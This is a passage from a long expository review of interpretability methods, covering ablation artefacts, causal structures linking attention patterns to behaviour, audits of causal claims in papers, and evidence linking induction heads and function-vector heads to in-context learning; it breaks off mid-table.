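The same work raises a problem with ablation itself. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to 2 removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0, as in zero ablation, goes past the value for "false". With m for the midpoint and Δ for the false value minus the true one, Ahmad and colleagues give the strength of the signal at any new value v as:

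λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m = 2 and Δ = −2, so v = 0 gives λ = −2. An experimenter who meant to remove the signal for "true" has therefore put in twice the signal for "false". Mean ablation comes closer to neutral on average, but it can still be far from neutral for a particular pair of statements.

Uniform attention has no such scale, but flattening every head still disturbs some models more than others. It greatly changes a head that puts 90% of its weight on a single token but hardly changes one that already attends almost evenly.

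A strong disturbance can do damage for reasons unrelated to the information it removes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that later activations may become incoherent when they combine an altered signal with unaltered ones, because training did not prepare the model for such combinations. The paper proposes measuring a component's importance by how much damage the least damaging replacement does. By that standard, the fall in OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads is an upper estimate of what those patterns contribute, since another replacement might have done less damage.

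In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily these combinations arise. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. The researchers also found activations outside the normal range in three widely used kinds of intervention on real language models.

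A departure from normal activations can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It can also activate a unit that no normal input activates, so that the model gives the expected answer through an abnormal mechanism. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand, an intervention changed the answer from B to A, apparently as intended, but it did so through a unit that was inactive for every normal example of A. In some contexts, the altered network then gave a third answer, C, which the intact network would not have given there.

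The results for the bracket models are similar, with little change on familiar strings and a substantial change on OOD strings. The original attention patterns may matter on OOD strings, or flattening attention may cause problems that appear only on those strings. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range and testing it in several contexts. Li and colleagues did the latter by testing both familiar and OOD strings.

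### From "no effect" to "no part"

One reply to these doubts is that several ablations agree. In the bracket task, the effect for each of the two head types had the same direction whether uniform or average patterns were used, and whether they were applied to all heads or to one at a time. In the question task, every version gave an effect near zero. Researchers often check their results this way because each replacement has its own peculiarities. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

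The agreement between ablations makes it unlikely that the results depend on a quirk of perfectly even attention. But the ablations may all have set off the same self-repair, which can follow any method of removing a component. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation step amplified the remaining signal on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from another text, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

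The versions that Li and colleagues used are also similar to each other, since they all change where heads attend and leave the values unchanged. In the question task, using average patterns may not remove the pattern of interest. The main auxiliary is the sixth word in both "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" and "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". If many test sentences have this form, a head's average pattern still points to the main auxiliary's position. Uniform attention doesn't have this weakness, so its result should carry more weight.

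*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) attributes part of the difficulty to the definition of causation behind these tests, under which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Tests based on this definition miss redundant causes.

The idea also fails for chains of causes. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, removing an attention head can leave the answer unchanged even though the head changes what a later layer computes and the answer depends on that layer.

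The null result in the question task is evidence that the models can follow the main-clause rule without these heads, but it doesn't show whether the intact models use them.

A more demanding test would stop the rest of the model from responding to the removal. After removing the name movers in GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues fixed the outputs of the heads their method had identified at their values in the intact model. The correct name's lead then dropped sharply, which showed that these heads had been maintaining the behaviour after the removal. In the question-forming models, a researcher could flatten the heads that attend to the main auxiliary and fix the outputs of the later heads in the same way. If the preference for the main auxiliary still did not change, it would be much harder to argue that the flattened heads contribute to it. A drop would be harder to interpret, because fixing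 some parts while changing others can produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

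## How can a pattern predict a behaviour it does not produce?

Flattening the attention patterns that predict a model's rule can leave its behaviour unchanged or, in some bracket models, move it closer to the rule. This can happen because a good predictor need not be a cause. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the difference with invented data on two genes. The activity of each gene correlates equally strongly with a trait, so either gene predicts it equally well. Gene A causes the trait, so switching it off weakens the trait. Gene B correlates with the trait only because a third factor influences both, so switching it off leaves the trait unchanged. The measurements alone can't show which gene to switch off to weaken the trait.

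They define a causal effect in terms of setting a variable, as opposed to observing it. X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value gives a different distribution of Y from setting it to some other value.

### Five possible causal structures

A pattern and a behaviour can occur together for at least five reasons. In the graphs below, an arrow means that one thing influences another, and "rule" stands for whatever parts of the network make its answers follow the rule.

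| Structure | Graph | Effect of removing the pattern | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | training → pattern → behaviour | Behaviour weakens | Putting the pattern back restores the behaviour |
| Common cause | pattern ← training → behaviour | None | The correlation disappears among models that are alike in the common cause |
| By-product | training → rule → behaviour; rule → pattern | None | Changing the rule changes the pattern, but not the other way round |
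| Opponent | training → rule → behaviour; rule → pattern; pattern → less of the behaviour | Behaviour gets stronger | Among models with the same rule, those with the pattern show less of the behaviour |
| Hidden contributor | training → pattern → behaviour; backup → behaviour when the pattern is missing | Little or none | Removing the pattern weakens the behaviour if the backup can't respond |

An ablation that changes nothing, as in the question task, therefore fits three of these structures: a common cause, a by-product and a hidden contributor. An ablation that changes the behaviour narrows the choice more, though the disturbance from the ablation can itself affect the behaviour.

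### Common causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010) gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together. One would suspect a common source underground, even without being able to see it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this idea precise in 1956. Suppose that two simultaneous events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance:

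Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B)

According to the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, there is then an earlier event C that makes both A and B more likely and satisfies:

Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent. Once we know whether C occurred, A tells us nothing more about B. In Reichenbach's term, C "screens off" A from B. (He was thinking of cases where neither event causes the other.)

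In the bracket task, A could be having a hierarchical head, B following NESTED, and C having more than one layer. By the counts reconstructed earlier, 87 of the 270 models have both the head and the rule, whereas we would expect about 43 if the two were independent. Depth accounts for part of this excess, since no one-layer model has either. But if the two were independent among the 180 deeper models, we would expect about 65 of those to have both, and 87 do. So depth doesn't screen off the head from the rule. Depth and weight decay together don't either, since Li and colleagues found that models with a hierarchical head still tended to score higher when both settings were the same.

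This leaves room for a common cause elsewhere in training, such as the random starting weights. In a trivial sense there always is one, because the settings and random seeds together determine the finished model, at least if the computation is exactly repeatable. Runs that share all of them would then be identical, leaving no variation to correlate. An informative explanation has to name something more specific, such as a circuit that forms early and leads to both the head and the rule.

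Screening off also doesn't prove that there is a common cause. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that variables that aren't common causes can satisfy Reichenbach's conditions, and that some common causes don't. For example, if a head influences the answer only through one later layer, that layer's output can screen off the head from the answer, even though the head is a cause of the answer. The principle itself does not seem to hold universally, and philosophers disagree about when it does.

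### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

The opponent structure is the least intuitive, so here is an invented example. Half of 200 models learn the hierarchical rule. The pattern appears in 90% of those models and in 10% of the rest. OOD accuracy starts at 0.2, rises by 0.7 if the model has learned the rule, and falls by 0.1 if it has the pattern:

accuracy = 0.2 + 0.7 × rule − 0.1 × pattern

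| Rule | Pattern | Number of models | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90 | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 0.1 |
| No | No | 90 | 0.2 |

Models with the pattern have an average accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Models without it average 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The pattern is a strong sign of high accuracy, but removing it would raise the accuracy of every model that has it by 0.10, bringing their average to 0.83.

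The rule is 80 percentage points more common among models with the pattern, which adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the difference between the two groups. The pattern's own effect subtracts 0.10, leaving a difference of 0.46. The correlation stays positive as long as the rule's contribution is larger than the pattern's own effect. With these effect sizes, a 15-point gap in how common the rule is would be enough.

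The size of the correlation is a poor guide to the pattern's own effect. If the pattern had no effect, models with it would average 0.83, and if it raised accuracy by 0.1, they would average 0.93. Models without it would average 0.27 in each case. All three populations would look much the same to a forecaster, although removing the pattern would raise accuracy in one, leave it unchanged in another and lower it in the third.

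Comparing models that have learned the same rule would reveal the opposition without ablation, since followers with the pattern score 0.8 and those without it score 0.9. But this requires a way to identify a model's rule without using its OOD accuracy. In the bracket task, OOD behaviour is the only measure of the rule, so a follower whose accuracy falls far enough would count as a non-follower.

### What kind of thing is a sign-matching head?

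Sign-matching heads identified on OOD strings seem to reduce OOD accuracy, because it rose when Li and colleagues flattened attention in models that have them. Heads identified on familiar strings seem more likely to improve accuracy, because it tended to fall after the same change. The same kind of head may therefore play different causal roles depending on the strings.

Li and colleagues conjecture that the opposing heads either are a side effect of learning NESTED or malfunction on OOD strings. They reject the idea that the heads are vestigial, like the first-bracket circuit, which seems to survive only without weight decay. Their reason is that sign-matching heads on OOD strings are more common in models trained with weight decay.

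In the side-effect explanation, the pattern is a by-product of the rule. Evolutionary biologists call a trait that arises as a by-product a spandrel, and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) mentions the human chin as a possible example. In the malfunction explanation, the head does something useful on familiar strings, but doing the same thing on OOD strings draws attention away from the violations.

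The evidence from weight decay is reasonable grounds for rejecting the idea that the head is a useless leftover. It doesn't help much in choosing between the other two explanations, because a useful head and a side effect that needs no extra weights would both survive weight decay.

Removing the heads helps test the two explanations, because it should cause errors on familiar strings if the heads are useful there. The losses were small, and the largest occurred in models with violation-detecting heads. These results fit the side-effect explanation slightly better, but a useful head with a backup could produce the same results.

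Weight decay makes two-layer models more likely to follow NESTED and three-layer models less likely to. If the heads are purely a side effect of the rule, weight decay should therefore make them more common at two layers and rarer at three. If the heads become more common at both depths, that would suggest that weight decay promotes them in some other way.

### Removing a pattern and preventing it

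So far, "removing the pattern" has meant altering a trained model. Preventing the pattern from forming during training can give the opposite result.

Suppose the models in the invented example need the pattern to learn the rule, but not to use it afterwards. Removing the pattern from a fully trained follower raises its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9. Preventing the pattern from the start stops the model from learning the rule, and its accuracy is only 0.2. The class-selective neurons that Ranadive studied behave somewhat like this, since suppressing them does much more harm early in training than late.

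Ablation can also make an unnecessary head look essential. Chen and colleagues describe a leftover part whose output other parts of the network have learned to cancel. If one head adds 3 to some quantity and a later head subtracts 3, the network would do just as well if it had never developed either. But removing only the first head leaves an error of −3.

#### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

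Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of preventing grammatical attention. Like Clark and colleagues, they looked for the BERT head that best identified the related word in each grammatical relation. They used the combined accuracy of these heads to measure how much grammatical attention a model had developed.

To control this kind of attention, they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

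loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

The prediction loss measures how badly the model fills in masked words. The sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser linked. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives from word i to word j, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises grammatical attention and a negative one rewards it. Because the penalty covers every head, the model can't avoid it by moving the pattern to a different head, as it might if only one head were ablated.

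They trained three models from different seeds for each version. The main test of grammar was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "These patients do respect themselves" is acceptable and "These patients do respect himself" is not. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing yields 0.5. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. After 100,000 training steps the averages were:

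| Grammatical attention during training | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising the pattern throughout training lowered the grammar score from 0.74 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The order of events also supports a connection, because in ordinary training grammatical attention rises abruptly and the BLiMP score rises soon afterwards. When the researchers made the pattern appear at a different time, grammar still improved after it did.

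Still, "necessary" is a strong word for this result. Models with the pattern suppressed scored well above 0.5, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar. Rewarding the pattern did not improve the grammar score, and it made models much worse at predicting words.

The penalty may also have changed more than grammatical attention. Grammatically related words are often close together, so penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, which could explain part of the lower grammar score. The researchers accept that, as in any experiment of this kind, a closely related factor might be responsible.

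The penalty's effect also depended on when it was lifted. Lifting it after 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower prediction loss than ordinary training, though the advantage faded with longer training. At around 6,000 steps, models still under the penalty began to improve quickly in another way, apparently by relying more on distant words. If the penalty lasted beyond this point, the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention never happened. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the transition at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues infer that grammatical attention competes with other useful strategies early in training, even though it supports grammar later.

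#### A cause that does not predict

Across 25 publicly released BERT models that differ only in their seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between grammatical attention and the BLiMP score. This is almost the reverse of the bracket result, because the pattern does not predict which of these models handles grammar better, even though training without it makes grammar worse.

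A likely reason is that ordinary training gives all these models the pattern to a similar degree. The remaining variation may be too small to affect their scores, or other differences between the models may hide its effect. In the bracket task, only about half of the deeper models have a hierarchical head, and this greater variation makes prediction much easier.

Li and colleagues did not train bracket models with a penalty on sign-matching attention. If the heads are a side effect of the rule, models trained this way should still learn NESTED, and their OOD accuracy might even rise. If the heads help a model learn the rule, fewer models should learn it. Wen and colleagues did change the training of bracket models, but their penalty applied to the models' answers, not to a particular attention pattern.

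### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to research on the insides of language models. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** do certain activations predict refusal? A positive answer shows that one can read off refusal from these activations. It does not show that the model uses them to decide.
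- **Intervention:** does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? A positive answer shows that the change works under the tested conditions. It does not show that the activations are the only mechanism, or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular occasion when the model gave in to a harmful request, would different activations have made it refuse?

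Evidence that an activation predicts a behaviour doesn't establish that it helps produce that behaviour. An activation could predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents some other concept that affects both. Only an intervention can reveal such a common cause.

The invented population has a different number for each level. Its equation for accuracy is part of what Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an independent random term. To represent an intervention, one replaces a variable's function with a constant.

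At the level of association, models with the pattern average 0.73 and models without it average 0.27. If we intervened to give every model the pattern, the average would be 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.45, because half of the models would follow the rule whether or not they had the pattern. Removing the pattern from every model would give 0.55. The average is now higher without the pattern because the intervention breaks the link between the rule and the pattern.

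The counterfactual concerns one model. Say it has the pattern and scores 0.8. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Use what we observed to infer what we did not. A model with the pattern scores 0.8 only if it has learned the rule.
2. Change the variable in question, here by removing the pattern.
3. Calculate the result with everything from step 1 held fixed. The model would have scored 0.9.

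Joshi and colleagues place ordinary patching at the level of intervention, not counterfactuals, because it comes without a model of what should stay fixed. They do so even though a researcher can run the same text through the same network twice and alter one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give a patient two different treatments at the same moment. What stays fixed matters because networks can self-repair, so the answer may depend on whether a backup component is free to respond. They list the conditions under which patching answers a counterfactual question as an open problem.

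### Estimands and identification

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. "Does the attention pattern matter for the rule?" could refer to at least three:

- the difference in average OOD accuracy between models with the pattern and models without it;
- the average change in OOD accuracy when someone removes the pattern from finished models;
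- the average change when someone trains models so that the pattern never forms.

In the invented population, the first is 0.46 and the second is 0.10. The third could range from a gain to a large loss, depending on whether models need the pattern to learn the rule.

A quantity is identified if the evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. The averages of 0.73 and 0.27 do not identify the effect of removing the pattern, because they would be the same in a population where the rule had no influence and the pattern alone raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.73. In that population, removing the pattern would lower accuracy by 0.46 instead of raising it by 0.10. Measuring more models would not help, because both explanations fit the two averages.

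We could tell these explanations apart if we knew which models had learned the rule, but only if we assume that nothing else influences both the pattern and the accuracy. An ablation doesn't require that assumption, but it requires others, such as that it removes the pattern without disrupting anything else.

### Do published claims match their evidence?

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also compared the level of 186 claims from 50 papers, judged by their wording, with the level of the evidence behind them. For evidence, probing counts as association and ablation as intervention. For wording, "is decodable from" counts as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that allows a stronger reading than the method supports (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were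 one level too high, and 12.4% of all the scored claims were two levels too high. Such wording was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers.

The figure is less reliable than it looks. The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight. When seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, classified the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share they classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 42% as overstated this time. Agreement on the level of a claim's wording also fell below the threshold set in advance.

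Much depends on how readers interpret a few common verbs. The instructions for annotators place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the same paper's checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Many authors probably use the word in the weaker sense. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could misread the wording and isn't evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

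By this standard, the main claim of Li and colleagues matches its evidence. They claim an association, that attention patterns predict a rule, and test it on held-out models. In the abstract, they add that patterns can "suppress rather than support the rule they predict". This is a claim about intervention, and they support it with ablations. There is still a mismatch, because the heads behind the prediction and the heads behind the suppression come from different sets of strings.

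#### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence from the right level isn't enough unless researchers state the assumptions behind it. A large effect from patching shows that something changed, but it identifies a mechanism only under further assumptions. They list three: the chosen components include every causal path to the behaviour, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the score measures the behaviour of interest. In their view, the study that found the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small should have stated and tested such assumptions.

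Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers on circuits, probes and similar methods. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person classified them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

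In a second audit, two human coders reviewed 30 papers. Again, neither found a section on assumptions in any paper, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. The first audit was small but did search the main text, so its result is more informative. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a measure of success for an argument about causes, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

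Checking whether a paper has a section with a particular title is also a strict test in a field that has no convention of including one. Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. They propose that papers should say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They recognise that this could become a formality.

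For the bracket ablations, such a statement would have to include the assumptions that higher OOD accuracy reflects better checking of nesting, and that the sign-matching heads cause the effect rather than other heads that occur with them. For the question task, it would include the assumption that no backup took over.

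## What did it take to link induction heads to in-context learning?

Induction heads are the best-known example of an attention pattern that recurs across many models and appears together with a capability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they may account for most in-context learning, the ability to use information in a prompt without changing the model's weights. Part of their evidence was a correlation, across 34 models, between when induction heads formed and when in-context learning improved. Later experiments supported the claim for one measure of in-context learning but mostly not for another, although both improve at about the time induction heads form.

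### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains A B and, further on, a second A. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, an induction head at the second A raises the probability of B with the help of a previous-token head:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head writes information about each token onto the token after it. The vector for B now also records that A came just before.
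2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches keys that record an A just before. B has such a key, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's values and output matrix raise the score of whichever token it attends to, in this case B.

The rule works whatever A and B are, so it can apply to sequences unlike any in training. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested this with tiny attention-only models, which have no feed-forward networks, in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. The training sequences were random tokens with a repeated stretch of 10 to 19 tokens. In the out-of-distribution sequences, the repeated stretch was 25 tokens long and all tokens were equally frequent. A two-layer model at first learned only which tokens were common, then abruptly learned to copy on both kinds of sequence. At the same time, the directions its first layer writes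 to lined up with the directions its second layer reads from.

A one-layer model never learned to copy, because a head in the first layer can't take into account what comes before the token it attends to. The one-layer bracket models had the same limitation.

Some models seem to use a different mechanism that would give the induction head the same attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then attends to the position after that one.

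### Scoring heads on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). They used random tokens because a head could attend to the right word in ordinary text merely by picking a plausible continuation.

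Researchers now often calculate the prefix-matching score from a sequence of N tokens that appears twice. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses N = 1,000 and this formula, where aᵢⱼ is again the attention weight from token i to token j:

score = 1/(N − 1) · Σ aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, with n = N and i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

For the sequence A B C A B C, N is 3 and the score uses only two attention weights, the one from the second A to the first B and the one from the second B to the first C. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is their average, 0.7.

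The copying score can't be calculated from the attention table alone. Olsson and colleagues converted each head's output directly into scores for the next token and measured how much of the increase went to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so they mostly raised the scores of other tokens. Researchers who select heads by prefix matching alone could mistake these for induction heads.

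### Two measures of in-context learning

One common measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy. The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". The answer isn't in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it.

Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ for the average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens:

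token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking geometric averages (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). They preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it also doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues rated each line of evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. In each cell below, the rating for "some" comes first.

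| Evidence | Kind | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared timing | Correlational | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| Changed architecture | Interventional | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Ablation | Causal | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | Not tested |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic | Strong / weak | Strong / no rating | Medium / no rating |

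The small models have one to six layers, and the largest of the large ones has 13 billion parameters.

#### Shared timing

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training. In the highlighted examples, it went from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then hardly changed. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer models showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction heads.

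The models' mistakes also fit the explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would produce that error, but a general improvement in prediction would not obviously do so.

Still, a common cause could explain the correlation. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn to combine heads from different layers during this window, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The large models also had only about 15 saved snapshots each, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous. Other parts of a model develop at about this time too, such as the previous-token heads that Trott tracked in Pythia.

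*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads form after fewer training tokens when the batch size (how much text a model processes per training step) is smaller or the training texts are shorter. In a simplified two-layer setting, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Researchers can therefore change when induction heads form and check whether the timing of in-context learning changes too.

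#### A changed architecture

Olsson and colleagues did this by changing the keys. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of token j with that of the token before it:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. One layer is now enough to form an induction head, because the key for B already contains information about A.

One-layer models with smeared keys showed the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with smeared keys showed it earlier than ordinary ones. This is better evidence than shared timing because the researchers caused the shift. But they did so by changing the architecture rather than the heads alone, so any other mechanism that uses the preceding token would also have become easier to learn. They tried the change only in one- and two-layer models, and concluded that induction heads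 are the minimal mechanism for the improvement and that larger models might use other mechanisms as well.

#### Ablation

For their main ablations, Olsson and colleagues ran each small model twice. They recorded all the attention patterns in the first run. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and forced every other head to keep its recorded pattern. This prevents later heads from redirecting their attention, but it also hides how a previous-token head contributes to an induction head's attention, because the induction head still attends to the right place when the previous-token head is ablated.

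In the small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. These models suit the method well because, with attention patterns fixed, the final scores are roughly the sum of each head's contribution. The contributions don't add up this simply in models with feed-forward networks, so the researchers were less confident about those models. They had no ablations for the large models.

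Removing most other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads help with ordinary prediction, and that removing them leaves more tokens whose prediction in-context learning can improve. A model can thus score higher on this measure after losing heads that help it predict.

#### Reverse engineering

In small attention-only models, researchers can read the two-step circuit from the weights by checking that the induction head's keys read what a previous-token head writes, and that the induction head's output matrix copies the attended token. This shows that the heads must contribute something to in-context learning, but not how much.

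Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more quantitative test in a comment published with the paper. His group replaced the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised patterns and compared the result with removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered only about 65%. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Even with this addition, the standard description leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a very small model.

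#### From copying to more abstract tasks

The claim linking induction heads to in-context learning in large models depended on the heads doing more than literal copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that met their definition of an induction head and also attended to the matching word in a translation. Another sorted phrases such as "March snake" and "blue cherry" into categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. They judged that these cases showed only that the claim is plausible.

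"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also argued that large models resemble small ones on nearly every curve measured. The token-loss difference was about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. But larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks, so this similarity could equally mean that the measure misses what distinguishes them from small ones.

### Function-vector heads

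*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function vector is an internal summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For instance, adding the vector for antonyms can make a model answer with an antonym when the prompt contains no antonym examples.

Researchers find the heads that supply this summary by patching:

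1. They run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. They replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how far the correct answer becomes more likely again.

The head's function-vector score is the average gain over many tasks. Unlike the prefix-matching score, it measures the effect of an intervention, not where the head attends.

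#### Separating heads that do both

Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads. If few-shot accuracy falls when researchers remove the top induction heads, the cause could be the loss of function-vector heads among them. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations on induction heads with low function-vector scores and, separately, on function-vector heads with low induction scores.

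Removing the function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing only the induction heads with low function-vector scores had no significant effect on accuracy, and in the larger models it did little more damage than removing random heads. However, induction heads strongly influenced the token-loss difference, so the two papers' results are compatible. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the earlier confusion to researchers treating the two measures as interchangeable.

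The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Excluding heads that belong to both groups also removes any head that helps with few-shot tasks through induction. The ablations show that pure induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in large models, so induction may still play a part.

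#### Heads that change type

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

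They offer two conjectures. Induction heads may be an early form of function-vector heads, which work better and so replace them. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall as they take on more functions. If so, heads with only the function-vector behaviour should matter less, but removing them substantially reduced few-shot accuracy.

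Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, so Olsson and colleagues would also have found shared timing if they had plotted it instead of the token-loss difference. A correlation that recurs across so many models was a good reason to investigate induction heads, but it would have supported either claim about what the heads do. Telling the claims apart required ablations scored separately on each measure.

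### Training a model not to copy

Ablating a finished model can't show whether it needed induction heads earlier in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by making induction heads less useful for lowering the loss. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with a method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

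The HAPAX model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. As a control, the researchers trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so the drop came from which tokens were excluded rather than how many.

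They then tested few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that require an answer not found by copying, such as naming capitals or translating words. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples anyway. In a second version, the researchers chose only examples with other answers:

| Few-shot prompts | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
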